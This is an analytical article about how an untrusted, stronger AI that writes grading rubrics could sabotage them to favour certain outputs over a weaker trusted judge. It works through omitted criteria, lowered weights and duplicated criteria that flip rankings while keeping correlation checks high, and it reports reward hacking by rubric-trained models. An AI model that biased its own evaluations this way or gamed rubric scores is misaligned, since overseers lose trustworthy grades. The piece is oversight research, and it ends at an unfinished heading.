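# Sabotage of grading criteria by an untrusted, stronger rubric author

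## Who writes the rubric, who applies it, and why trust matters

A rubric is a written list of criteria, with a rule for combining them, that a grader uses to score a piece of work. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics. AI developers now use them to grade large language models, because many of the models' tasks, such as answering a medical question or writing a research report, have no single right answer that a program could look up. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the practice, gives a rubric four defining properties: its criteria are written in plain language, they have an explicit relation to one another, each covers something separate, and independent graders can check each one and reach the same verdict.

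Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can also take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A rubric for the chatbot's answer might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen taken with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist first | 0.7 |
| Mentions an alternative such as paracetamol | 0.3 |
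| Avoids telling him to stop the warfarin | 0.9 |

The weights are the ones that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave to essential, important and optional criteria and to pitfalls, meaning mistakes that an answer should avoid. Their combining rule is a weighted sum, which they divide by the total weight so that scores run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

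Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer satisfies that criterion and 0 otherwise. The four weights add up to 2.9. An answer that does everything except send the family to a pharmacist scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. An answer that leaves out only the bleeding warning scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66, which is a high score given that it lacks the one fact the daughter needed. Some systems also allow negative weights. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for rubric grading, a criterion with a negative weight subtracts a penalty when the judge finds the fault it describes, and the score cannot fall below zero.

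The other common rule is all-must-pass, under which one failed criterion fails the output. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used this rule, with a judge answering Yes or No to each check. Both of the imperfect answers about warfarin would fail. The rule has no weights, so the standard depends entirely on which criteria are on the list.

This kind of grading uses three models. The author writes the rubric, the evaluated model produces outputs, and the judge grades them against the rubric. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was evaluated. The scores also served as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well. In such a setup, the author's choices shape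 the evaluated model's later behavior as well as its grade.

In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge receives one output and one criterion, returns pass or fail, and never sees the other fourteen criteria for that task. Rao and Callison-Burch also put each criterion in a separate call, so that a judge's impression of one quality does not affect its verdict on another. But a judge that sees only one criterion cannot notice that another is missing. Other setups show the judge the whole rubric and ask for a single overall score, which leaves room for its own sense of what matters. When the verdict follows the listed criteria, though, an evaluator cannot apply a criterion that its rubric does not contain, as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out.

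### Why a strong model gets the job

Each task needs only one rubric, but a judge can apply it thousands of times, so developers can save money by having an expensive model write the rubric and a cheap one apply it. The more important reason to use a stronger author is that it can supply knowledge the judge lacks. A judge that cannot solve an olympiad problem will struggle to recognize a correct solution, but it may manage well enough if the rubric lists the steps that a correct solution must contain.

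*Graders should cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested this idea by giving grading models "privileged information", material that the evaluated models do not see, including reference answers, rating guidelines and descriptions of images. On RewardBench, where a grader must pick the response that people preferred from each of 2,985 pairs, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 82.1% of the time unaided and 88.0% with guidelines. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.1% unaided, so guidelines improved Flash's accuracy about as much as switching to the stronger grader did.

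For part of that test, Gemini Pro wrote the guidelines by distilling them from 20 rated responses in each category, a small-scale example of a stronger author writing for a weaker judge.

Their results on Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, show more clearly which kinds of help improve grading. Gemini Flash graded answers from two stronger models, Gemini Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers measured how well its ratings correlated with the average of about five people's. The correlation was 0.280 without help, 0.283 with a guideline alone, 0.492 with a reference answer alone, and 0.578 with all three kinds of help together, which was higher than an individual human grader's. The guideline was a single generic remark that a correct answer may be concise, so this is weak evidence against detailed rubrics. The results do suggest that the benefit comes from specific knowledge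 of the right answer, and that good but general grading advice adds little. When Zhou and colleagues supplied full human-written solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, the best grader's correlation with human experts rose by 0.37, to 0.71.

All of this help was honest. People wrote the reference answers, and the guidelines came either from the researchers or from a model summarizing human ratings. The study shows that a weaker grader will make good use of information it could not have produced, and there is no reason to think it would use that information less if the source were dishonest. Privileged information also did not reduce a grader's tendency to favor its own outputs, which matters when the rubric's author and the evaluated model are related. That tendency could account for 43.3% of Gemini Pro's grading errors without the extra information and 45.5% with it.

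Gunjal and colleagues found a similar pattern with rubrics themselves. Rubrics improved judges' agreement with human preferences at every judge size, and most for the smallest. Here too, it mattered whether the rubric's author had seen a good answer. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded using physicians' rubrics, models trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% when the rubrics' author had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. Models trained on human-written rubrics scored 34.8%.

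It is less clear how strong the author must be. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports an experiment on human preferences between images in which the judge was always Gemini 3.1 Pro and only the rubric's author changed. The judge agreed with people 75.9% of the time with no rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, and 79.2% with rubrics Gemini 3.1 Pro had written itself. A developer with a judge that good loses less than two points of agreement by choosing a much weaker author. The case for a strong author is best when the judge is weak and the subject is hard, but that is also when the judge is least able to check the rubric.

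### Trusted, untrusted and scheming

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes scheming as "pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other agenda", where an aligned model is one that has the goals its developers intended. Developers can't reliably rule out scheming by looking inside a capable model. The essay *Untrusted smart models and trusted dumb models* therefore takes the cautious approach of measuring whether a model is capable enough to scheme at all, for example with quiz questions about strategy and about its own situation. Overseers can trust a model that fails, because it is too weak to scheme, but they continue to treat a model that passes as untrusted.

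"Untrusted" therefore describes what the overseers know about a model. A well-intentioned model can still be untrusted, and the essay estimated that scheming is less than 50% likely to become a notable problem before AI makes human labor obsolete. But the method tends to classify models as untrusted if they know enough to write a good rubric for a hard task, and the models it classifies as trusted tend to be the ones that need help writing one.

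In this case, an untrusted, stronger author writes the rubric and a trusted, weaker judge applies it. The author could have a stake in the grades if the evaluated model is the author itself, a later version of it, or another model from the same developer. Parts of this arrangement are already ordinary practice. Asgari and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 write rubrics that the weaker Claude Sonnet 5.5 applied. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model trained on rubrics it had proposed itself and a separate judge applied them, though the judges compared were at least as large as the model being trained. Neither project showed any sign of bad faith by the rubric author.

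### What sabotage is not

Sabotaging a rubric means writing or editing it so that it favors certain outputs for reasons hidden from its users. Several more common failures produce grades that look similar.

Honest error is the hardest to distinguish from sabotage. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) lists missing criteria and miscalibrated weights among the standard faults of rubrics, and *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, holds that model-written rubrics still fall short of experts' and need expert review. If an author leaves the bleeding warning out of the warfarin rubric, the remaining text is the same whether the omission was accidental or deliberate. A saboteur would differ only in choosing omissions that help particular outputs and that reviewers are likely to miss, whereas honest omissions occur wherever the author's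 knowledge or attention fails. Detection rates for honest errors are therefore probably too high as estimates for deliberate ones.

A judge can also misapply a sound rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared several judges with a panel of three frontier models on the same criteria and responses. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of scientific ones, while the stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of both. A typical mistake was to credit a criterion that asks for two things when the response contained only one. Small judges do better when rubrics have a uniform format. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured an 8-billion-parameter judge at 0.888 accuracy on rubrics they had rewritten to have six criteria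 each. On science rubrics of varying length, it reached only 0.609, though this was an F1 score rather than accuracy. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak judges could not tell expert human writing from a model's even with rubrics. A better judge can remedy misapplication but cannot correct for a criterion missing from the rubric.

The evaluated model can also game the grading. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, it learned to get credit for criteria it had not met. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. A stronger judge reduced this sharply, but judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training, whose answers were more accurate and concise. The rubrics had rewarded completeness and left other failures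 unspecified, which no one had planned but which might have produced a result that would satisfy a saboteur.

### Is a rubric easier to check than the outputs?

People who favor strong authors can point out that a rubric is about the easiest part of the process to inspect. It is short and in ordinary language, and its users can lock it before any grading starts, so the author cannot adjust it afterwards to suit a particular output. *SoK* similarly argues that rubrics are the only grading method that lets people check every reason for a grade against a criterion. Restricting an untrusted model to writing a twelve-line rubric also looks much safer than letting it grade outputs directly, which would require its overseers to examine thousands of separate judgments, any of which might be crooked.

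This is a good argument, especially when one rubric serves many outputs, but it weakens when every task gets its own rubric. Gunjal and colleagues generated between 7 and 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, or between 140,000 and 400,000 criteria in total, which is more than any person would read. A single generic list would be easy to read, but in their tests, models trained with one performed worse because it missed what particular prompts required.

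The opposing view starts from the rubric author's large influence on grades. When Asgari and colleagues kept the judge and the outputs fixed and changed only the rubric's content, the share of correct outputs that passed ranged from 2% to 100%. Changing the judge moved it by a few points. *SoK* warns that a poor rubric can force the same mistake onto every answer. The grades would then be consistent but wrong, and a reviewer looking for erratic grading would find none.

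Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that a reviewer can read and challenge a wrong entry on a list, but has to redo the author's work to find a missing one. Their evidence bears on rubrics partly by analogy, because they studied word lists, synonyms and software tests more than prose rubrics. They also mostly used models that answered in one pass without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap between judging and enumerating on their word lists, where a compact rule defined the right answer. The argument still carries over well, because developers appoint a strong author for knowledge the judge lacks, and a judge without that knowledge is badly placed to notice when it is left out.

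Both views can be right about the same rubric, because readability helps a checker judge the criteria that are there but not notice one that is missing. Someone who knows nothing about medicine can read the four warfarin criteria in a few seconds and find each of them sensible. If the first criterion, which covers bleeding, is deleted, the other three look just as sensible, but an answer that never mentions bleeding can now get full marks. A pharmacist would notice the omission at once. Catching an omission therefore depends largely on what the checker has besides the rubric. *SoK* calls for expert review of any rubric that a model drafted, and for a trial run of the judge and rubric on answers with known outcomes before they grade real ones. Both measures bring in knowledge that did not come from the rubric's author.

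## How a missing criterion or a changed weight alters a score

A parent asks a chatbot how to treat a child's fever, how much medicine to give and when the child can go back to school. The rubric has five criteria with weights that add up to 10, and two outputs, A and B, meet different ones:

| Criterion | Weight | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives correct advice | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the warning sign that calls for urgent care | 3 | Yes | No |
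| Cites a medical guideline | 1 | No | Yes |
| Is clear | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is complete (covers every part of the question) | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | **10** | **8** | **7** |

A wins by a point. It is less thorough than B, but it tells the parent when to go to hospital.

Any of three small edits makes B the winner, even though the judge makes no mistakes. If the author leaves out the warning-sign criterion, B wins by 7 to 5 out of 7. If the author keeps it but lowers its weight from 3 to 1, B wins by 7 to 6 out of 8. If the author keeps the warning-sign criterion at weight 3 but lists completeness three times in different words, B wins by 9 to 8 out of 12.

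*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from rubrics that weight all criteria equally. In one, an answer that names the wrong capital of France beats the correct answer because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, a less informative answer about longer opening hours wins because it earns credit for the same recommendation under three overlapping criteria.

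The edits also change which outputs pass a fixed threshold. With a pass mark of 75%, A passes and B fails under the original rubric. Once the warning-sign criterion is removed, B scores 100% and A fails with 71%. If an output must meet every criterion to pass, both outputs fail the original rubric and B passes the shortened one.

### When an edit reverses a pair

Let $a_j$ be 1 if output A meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it does not, and define $b_j$ in the same way for B. A's lead over B is then

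$$G = \sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j)$$

Each term in the sum is one criterion's contribution to the gap. In the fever example, the warning sign contributes +3, the guideline and completeness contribute −1 each, and the other two criteria contribute nothing, so $G = 1$.

Dropping criterion $k$ removes its term and leaves $G - w_k(a_k - b_k)$. If A was ahead, this is negative only when

$$w_k (a_k - b_k) > G$$

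Dropping a criterion reverses a pair only when it contributes more than the gap between the two scores, which means the remaining criteria together favor the other output. Dropping the warning sign criterion reverses this pair because it contributes 3 points and A leads by only 1. Each point taken off that criterion's weight reduces A's lead by a point, so cutting the weight from 3 to 2 produces a tie and cutting it further reverses the pair. Each extra copy of the completeness criterion also reduces A's lead by a point, so one extra copy produces a tie and two reverse the pair. Dividing the scores by the total weight doesn't change these results, because it shrinks both scores by the same factor.

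The condition limits which pairs of outputs a saboteur can reorder. Removing a criterion that both outputs meet, or that both fail, does not change their order. If A meets everything that B meets and something more, no set of positive weights can put B ahead. Dropping a criterion of weight 3 can only reverse pairs that were less than 3 points apart, so a single omission cannot lift an output that the original rubric scores very low above one that it scores very high.

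This is less reassuring when comparing two models instead of two outputs. The formula for the gap still holds if $a_j$ and $b_j$ stand for the share of each model's outputs that meet criterion $j$. If one model routinely omits warning signs, leaving out the criterion for them helps that model on every task where it omits them, and these gains add up instead of canceling. A rubric author with information about the evaluated models' tendencies could predict this before seeing any outputs, so locking the rubric before grading starts would not prevent it.

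### Why average agreement hides the change

Someone who wanted to know whether an edit mattered might score a few hundred outputs with both versions of the rubric and correlate the two sets of scores. The result depends on the weights and on how strongly the criteria correlate with one another. psychmeta's *composite_r_matrix*, a function for the statistics language R, uses the standard formula for the correlation between two weighted composites, and for two rubrics drawing on the same criteria it becomes

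$$\rho = \frac{\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{w})\,(\mathbf{v}^{T}\mathbf{R}\,\mathbf{v})}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ holds the original weights, $\mathbf{v}$ holds the edited weights, with 0 for a dropped criterion, and $\mathbf{R}$ is the table of correlations between criteria. The formula puts all criteria on the same scale, which for yes-or-no criteria means assuming that outputs meet each one about equally often.

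Suppose a rubric has $n$ equally weighted criteria, every two of them correlate at $r$, and the author keeps only $m$. The formula then simplifies to

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{m\,[1+(n-1)r]}{n\,[1+(m-1)r]}}$$

If a rubric has ten criteria that correlate with each other at 0.5, dropping five of them leaves a correlation of 0.96 between the old scores and the new. The scores change little because outputs that meet the missing criteria also tend to meet the remaining ones. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation between the old and new scores falls to 0.71.

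Two rubrics can correlate at 0.96 and still order many pairs differently. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two rubrics that correlate at $\rho$ disagree about the order of a randomly chosen pair with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 9% at 0.96 and 25% at 0.71. Most of these pairs have close scores, where a user is least likely to notice that the order is wrong.

The three edits to the fever rubric give similar figures:

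| Rubric | A | B | Correlation with original, criteria uncorrelated | Correlation with original, criteria correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8/10 | 7/10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warning sign dropped | 5/7 | 7/7 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Warning sign cut from 3 to 1 | 6/8 | 7/8 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Completeness listed three times | 8/12 | 9/12 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A checker who saw 0.98 or 0.99 would probably approve the edited rubric, although it prefers the answer without the warning.

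Correlation is an even worse guide when a criterion covers a rare failure. Suppose that 98% of outputs name the warning sign, that outputs meet each of the other criteria half the time, and that the criteria are uncorrelated. Dropping the warning-sign criterion now leaves a correlation of 0.98, up from 0.82, even though the scores no longer penalize the 2% of outputs that omit the sign. The correlation stays high because a criterion that nearly every output meets adds little to the spread of scores.

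### Why weights usually matter little

Psychologists have known for decades that weighted sums can still predict well when their weights are somewhat wrong. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) shows that the accuracy lost through a wrong weight grows with the square of the error. If the right coefficient for a single predictor is 0.9, using any value from 0.8 to 1.0 leaves at most an extra 1% of the variance (the spread in outcomes) unexplained.

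Wainer then asked what happens if a forecaster makes all the weights equal instead of trying to find the right ones. For $k$ uncorrelated predictors whose true coefficients are uniformly distributed between 0.25 and 0.75, Wainer put the expected loss at $k/96$ of the variance. The proof mistakenly leaves the density of the uniform distribution out of an integral. The correct figure is $k/48$, which for two predictors is about 4% instead of 2%, still a small loss. Following earlier work by the statistician Samuel Wilks, Wainer also said that almost any weights yield the same predictions if each variable is scored in the right direction and the variables correlate positively with one another.

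*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a study that predicted the grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Predictions made with the best possible weights correlated at 0.69 with the actual grades, and those made with equal weights correlated at 0.60. Dawes and a colleague also drew 10,000 sets of weights at random, fixing only whether each weight was positive or negative, and these averaged 0.51. People who predicted the grades by judgment averaged 0.33. Dawes called this a flat maximum, meaning that changing the weights near their best values barely changes the output.

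So an honest mistake in a rubric's weights should usually do little harm on average. But this work is less reassuring about sabotage, for two reasons. First, an average over 10,000 random draws does not describe the effect of an edit chosen to help particular outputs. Second, the results concern weights on variables that somebody has already chosen well, and in rubric grading the untrusted author chooses the variables. Dawes wrote that people are good at choosing variables and bad at combining them, and quoted an earlier conclusion that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at".

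### Close contests among good outputs

The equal-weights argument also works less well for choosing the best option than for rating all of them. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, accepted the theorems but denied that they apply to that choice. An option that is worse than another in every respect loses under any weights, so it can be ruled out. The remaining options are better in some respects and worse in others, and among them the attributes correlate negatively.

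McClelland worked through a case in which a moderate trade-off between two attributes gives them a correlation of −0.93. If the true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, scores based on equal weights explain only about 12% of the variance in the true scores. McClelland also cites an automobile club that rated 24 cars on 11 attributes. The best car scored 68 points under the club's own weights, but equal weights would have picked a car that scored 59 under those same weights.

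In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and the city could not agree on how to weigh its power to stop an attacker against the injuries it would cause. Researchers had ballistics experts rate the candidates and then weighted the considerations equally. Dawes considered this a success because it found a bullet that was better than the existing one on both counts, and all parties accepted it. McClelland drew a different lesson, noting that stopping power and low risk of injury correlated at −0.98 and that only three of the 80 bullets could have ranked first, whatever the weights. If stopping power had deserved a weight of 0.7, the equal-weights choice would have had only 65% of the value of the best bullet.

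*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) takes the opposite view, because rank order stays almost constant whatever the weights. This is plausible for a mixed pool of candidates, where the strong ones are strong at most things. McClelland's argument fits rubric grading better when the outputs come from good models of similar ability. These outputs meet most criteria, and they often differ by a trade-off, such as A's warning sign against B's completeness. A correlation across outputs of very mixed quality will therefore overstate how well two rubrics agree on the comparisons people care about.

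According to McClelland, losses stay small even when weights are rough, as long as they are in the right order of importance, so it helps to check their order when reviewing a rubric. Most reviewers could say whether naming a warning sign matters more than citing a guideline, so they could notice if the warning sign's weight were cut from 3 to 1, which would make the two equal. This check limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because a weight of 1.5 keeps the order and still gives B the win.

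### When a model trains on the score

So far the outputs have stayed the same while the rubric changed. If the scores are used as rewards in training, the evaluated model's outputs change in response, and meeting one criterion may no longer predict meeting the others. Good answers may name the warning sign and also be clear and complete, but a model rewarded only for clarity and completeness can drop the warning sign without losing reward.

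Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyzed this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person always wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A machine optimizes a proxy, a stand-in for the person's real goal, that includes only $J$ of the attributes, where $J < L$. They proved that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were any higher, the machine could raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes, so the state could not have been final.

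A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any such proxy eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. The first is that increasing an attribute without limit lowers others until the trade is no longer worthwhile. The second is that at least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best arrangement sets each at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, optimizing it sets those two at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their plot of the optimization, the real total rises at first, then levels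 off and falls while the proxy keeps improving. The same happened whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

The theorems apply only partly to rubrics. A rubric score has a ceiling, and an omitted quality does not always compete with the listed ones. Adding a warning, for example, may take only a sentence. Training also usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. Unbounded harm is therefore unrealistic. The weaker claim, that training will reduce an unlisted quality when it conflicts with a listed one, seems to merit serious attention. It matches the results of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose rubric-trained model became less accurate and less concise.

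Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. The first is to require the machine to leave the missing attributes unchanged, so that gains on the proxy are real gains. This is hard to arrange for attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy as the world changes, so that at each step it includes the attributes that matter most. For rubrics, this would mean adding criteria during training. That makes good sense with an honest author, but with a dishonest one it helps only if somebody else decides what to add.

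### Two measurements

The theory predicts that changing the weights has a small effect on average but occasionally reverses the order of two responses with close scores. Yang and colleagues tested the average effect by changing only the weights, keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. They used six collections of paired responses in which the better response was already known, and counted how often the better response scored higher.

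To set the weights, a model (GPT-4.1 in the main experiment) compared the criteria two at a time and picked the one that mattered more for the task. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if it was the same both times. They then calculated the weights that best fitted all the comparisons. These weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights, depending on the collection. With other models as judge or weight-setter, the largest gain was 5 points. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to assign the weights directly, accuracy changed by less than one point in either direction.

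These effects are small, as Wainer and Dawes would lead one to expect. They are also net effects. A gain of 4.2 points means that at least 4.2% of pairs got a different result, and the share could be higher because some pairs may have changed for the worse. Yang and colleagues also moved from neutral weights to better ones, and nobody in the experiment was trying to choose bad weights. A hostile author could set a weight close to zero, which is almost the same as omitting the criterion. Four or five points is therefore a fair estimate of what careful weighting gains, but it is weak evidence of how much a hostile author could take away.

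The effects were larger when the scores were used as training rewards. Yang and colleagues trained three small open models on rubric scores and measured how often a judge preferred the models' answers to reference answers, with a correction for length. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with the improved weights. Across the three models, the improved weights produced gains two to three times as large as equal weights did. Equal weights still improved every model on every benchmark, so the collapse that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe did not occur in training runs of this length.

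Reversals occurred in a study of school essays. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analyzed 30 Korean essays, six by students and six by each of four language models. Three university students of Korean language and literature had scored them on 16 criteria worth 100 points: 40 for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. The models' essays averaged 71.79 and the students' 53.44, a gap of 18.35 points.

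Because the total is a weighted sum, this gap can be divided among the criteria, just as A's lead over B can. Twelve criteria favored the models, by 23.39 points in all, and four favored the students, by 5.04. Almost no plausible edit would reverse a gap this wide and spread across so many criteria. Spelling and suitable register together contributed 8.19 points, so dropping both would still have left the models about ten points ahead. For the students to catch up through weights alone, the four criteria that favored them, two of which concerned creativity, would have needed more than four and a half times their weight.

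The order of two of the models was much less secure. Llama3.1 averaged 69.44 and Solar 67.67, but when Park and Han gave content, organization and expression equal weight, Solar moved ahead, 72.31 to 72.02. The two had tied on content. With the new weights, Llama3.1's lead on expression fell from 2.33 points to 1.56, while Solar's lead on organization grew from 0.56 to 1.85. Llama3.1 stayed ahead when all 16 criteria had equal weight.

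The study is small, and Park and Han ran these checks after seeing the data. Llama3.1's lead was also uncertain from the start, since scores within each group of six essays varied by nearly eight points and one of the three readers had already placed Solar higher. But published rankings often rest on leads of that size. Someone who tested the new weights by checking whether they still separated students from models would have approved them, because that gap had grown to about 23 points.

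## Experiments that change the rubric and keep the judge

The examples so far assumed a judge that applies every criterion correctly. Real judges make mistakes and have biases, so only experiments can show how much the rubric's author affects the verdict. The most direct design keeps the judge and the outputs fixed and changes only the rubric.

### The same judges with different rubrics

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 1,147 pairs of responses in which people had already marked the better one. They picked hard pairs from existing collections, including many in which the worse response looked better because it was much longer, more neatly formatted or more confident in tone. Expert annotators then wrote a rubric for each instruction, usually four to six yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the responses. Each judge chose the better response with no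 rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges in the comparison scored 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, with most gaining about 27. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, scored 13 points higher with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own. The gap between human and self-written rubrics was largest on safety, where the right response is often a refusal. DeepSeek-v3.2 judged 31% of the safety pairs correctly with its own rubrics and 95% with human ones.

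People depended on the rubric just as much. Two experienced graders judged 100 of the pairs and were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini's own accuracy on the same pairs fell from 83% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues required the graders to follow the rubric they were given, so the drop doesn't show whether the graders would have noticed that something was wrong with it.

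When the researchers matched model-written rubrics against the human ones, five generation methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. A generated criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject the same responses as the human one, so a vaguer version of the right criterion did not count. The method with the best coverage also had an advantage, because it began from broad criteria that people had chosen.

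Missing criteria may not have been the main problem, though. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash random selections from the human criteria. It was right 75.4% of the time with two criteria and 85.3% with up to eight. Two criteria out of about five is roughly 40% coverage, similar to that of the model-written rubrics, yet Gemini 3 Flash was right only 58.0% of the time with its own rubrics. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that irrelevant criteria caused much of the loss in accuracy by outweighing the relevant ones. It also suggests that dropping criteria at random does limited harm, but a saboteur would choose which ones to drop.

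One of the pairs shows how a reasonable-looking rubric can reverse the right verdict. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric required a response to notice the missing rate, ask for it and avoid guessing. One response did that, and the other assumed a rate of 3% and calculated a total. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic under whatever assumptions the response made, so the judge accepted the guess and rejected the response that asked for the rate.

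Nobody in this experiment was trying to mislead, and in the main comparison each model judged with rubrics it had written itself. The results are strong evidence that rubrics influence verdicts, but they do not measure how much a stronger author could deliberately mislead a weaker judge. The pairs were also unusually hard, so the gap should be smaller on ordinary pairs.

### Closing the gap with outside information

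By June 2026, the method in *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) had almost closed the gap. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it reached 82.8% on the same 1,147 pairs, compared with 59.0% for rubrics the judge wrote itself and 83.1% for the human rubrics.

Their system builds one bank of about a thousand criteria instead of writing a new rubric for each prompt. The criteria come from about 36,000 pairs of responses in which people had marked the better one. A model looks at each pair and proposes criteria that tell the better response from the worse. The system then learns weights that put the better response clearly ahead, finds the pairs it still gets wrong or nearly wrong, and adds criteria to separate those. For a new prompt, a small network selects six criteria from the bank.

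Much of the improvement came from the labeled pairs. When the researchers asked the model for criteria describing a good response, instead of criteria separating the two responses it was given, accuracy fell by 9.3 points. It fell to 64.3% when they weighted the six selected criteria equally, a much larger effect than the few points Yang and colleagues gained from better weights. It is also unclear how general the result is, because RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the collection that Sun and colleagues trained on. They removed training examples whose text overlapped with the test, but the system may still have learned preferences specific to that collection.

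The bank also helped weaker judges. Sun and colleagues had built it using a different model, but it raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 51.8% with its own rubrics to 80.3%. On three broader benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% with no rubric, 78.5% with its own rubrics and 87.2% with the bank. A mediocre rubric made a good judge worse, so a rubric can cause a judge to get a verdict wrong that it would have got right unaided.

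The most important number in the study for judging the risk of sabotage may be 26.8%, the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two kinds of rubric, learned or human, led to the right answer. Overall, the two were almost equally accurate. Sun and colleagues were not testing for sabotage, and the learned and human rubrics differ in more ways than a sabotaged rubric would differ from its original. Still, the result shows that a rubric author choosing between two such rubrics could change which outputs win on more than a quarter of the comparisons while hardly changing overall accuracy.

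Rubrics that a model writes for each prompt still lead to much lower accuracy than human rubrics. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, gave the rubric-writing model an organized library of human rubrics for 917 RubricBench prompts and tested it on 230 others. Accuracy rose from 47.1% to 53.3%, still about 22 points below the same judge's accuracy with human rubrics.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Rubricon* that models cannot properly judge the rubrics they write, so their system also checks how example responses score. It prefers criteria that a stronger model's responses meet more often than a weaker model's, and it deletes criteria that clearly favor the weaker one. The rankings its rubrics produced agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% more than the best competing method's did. The filter is a sensible way to catch unintentional errors, but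 it treats an advantage for the stronger model as a sign of quality, so it would keep a criterion that favored that model for a bad reason.

Sometimes the choice of rubric author matters much less. *RUBAS* (2026), a paper on training AI agents to act safely, compared rubrics from GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5 with a human-revised one. On 200 training examples, the rubrics gave broadly consistent scores, although the human-revised one was generally stricter. The rubrics all scored outputs on the same dimensions, which probably left each author with less to decide.

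### A strong author with weaker judges

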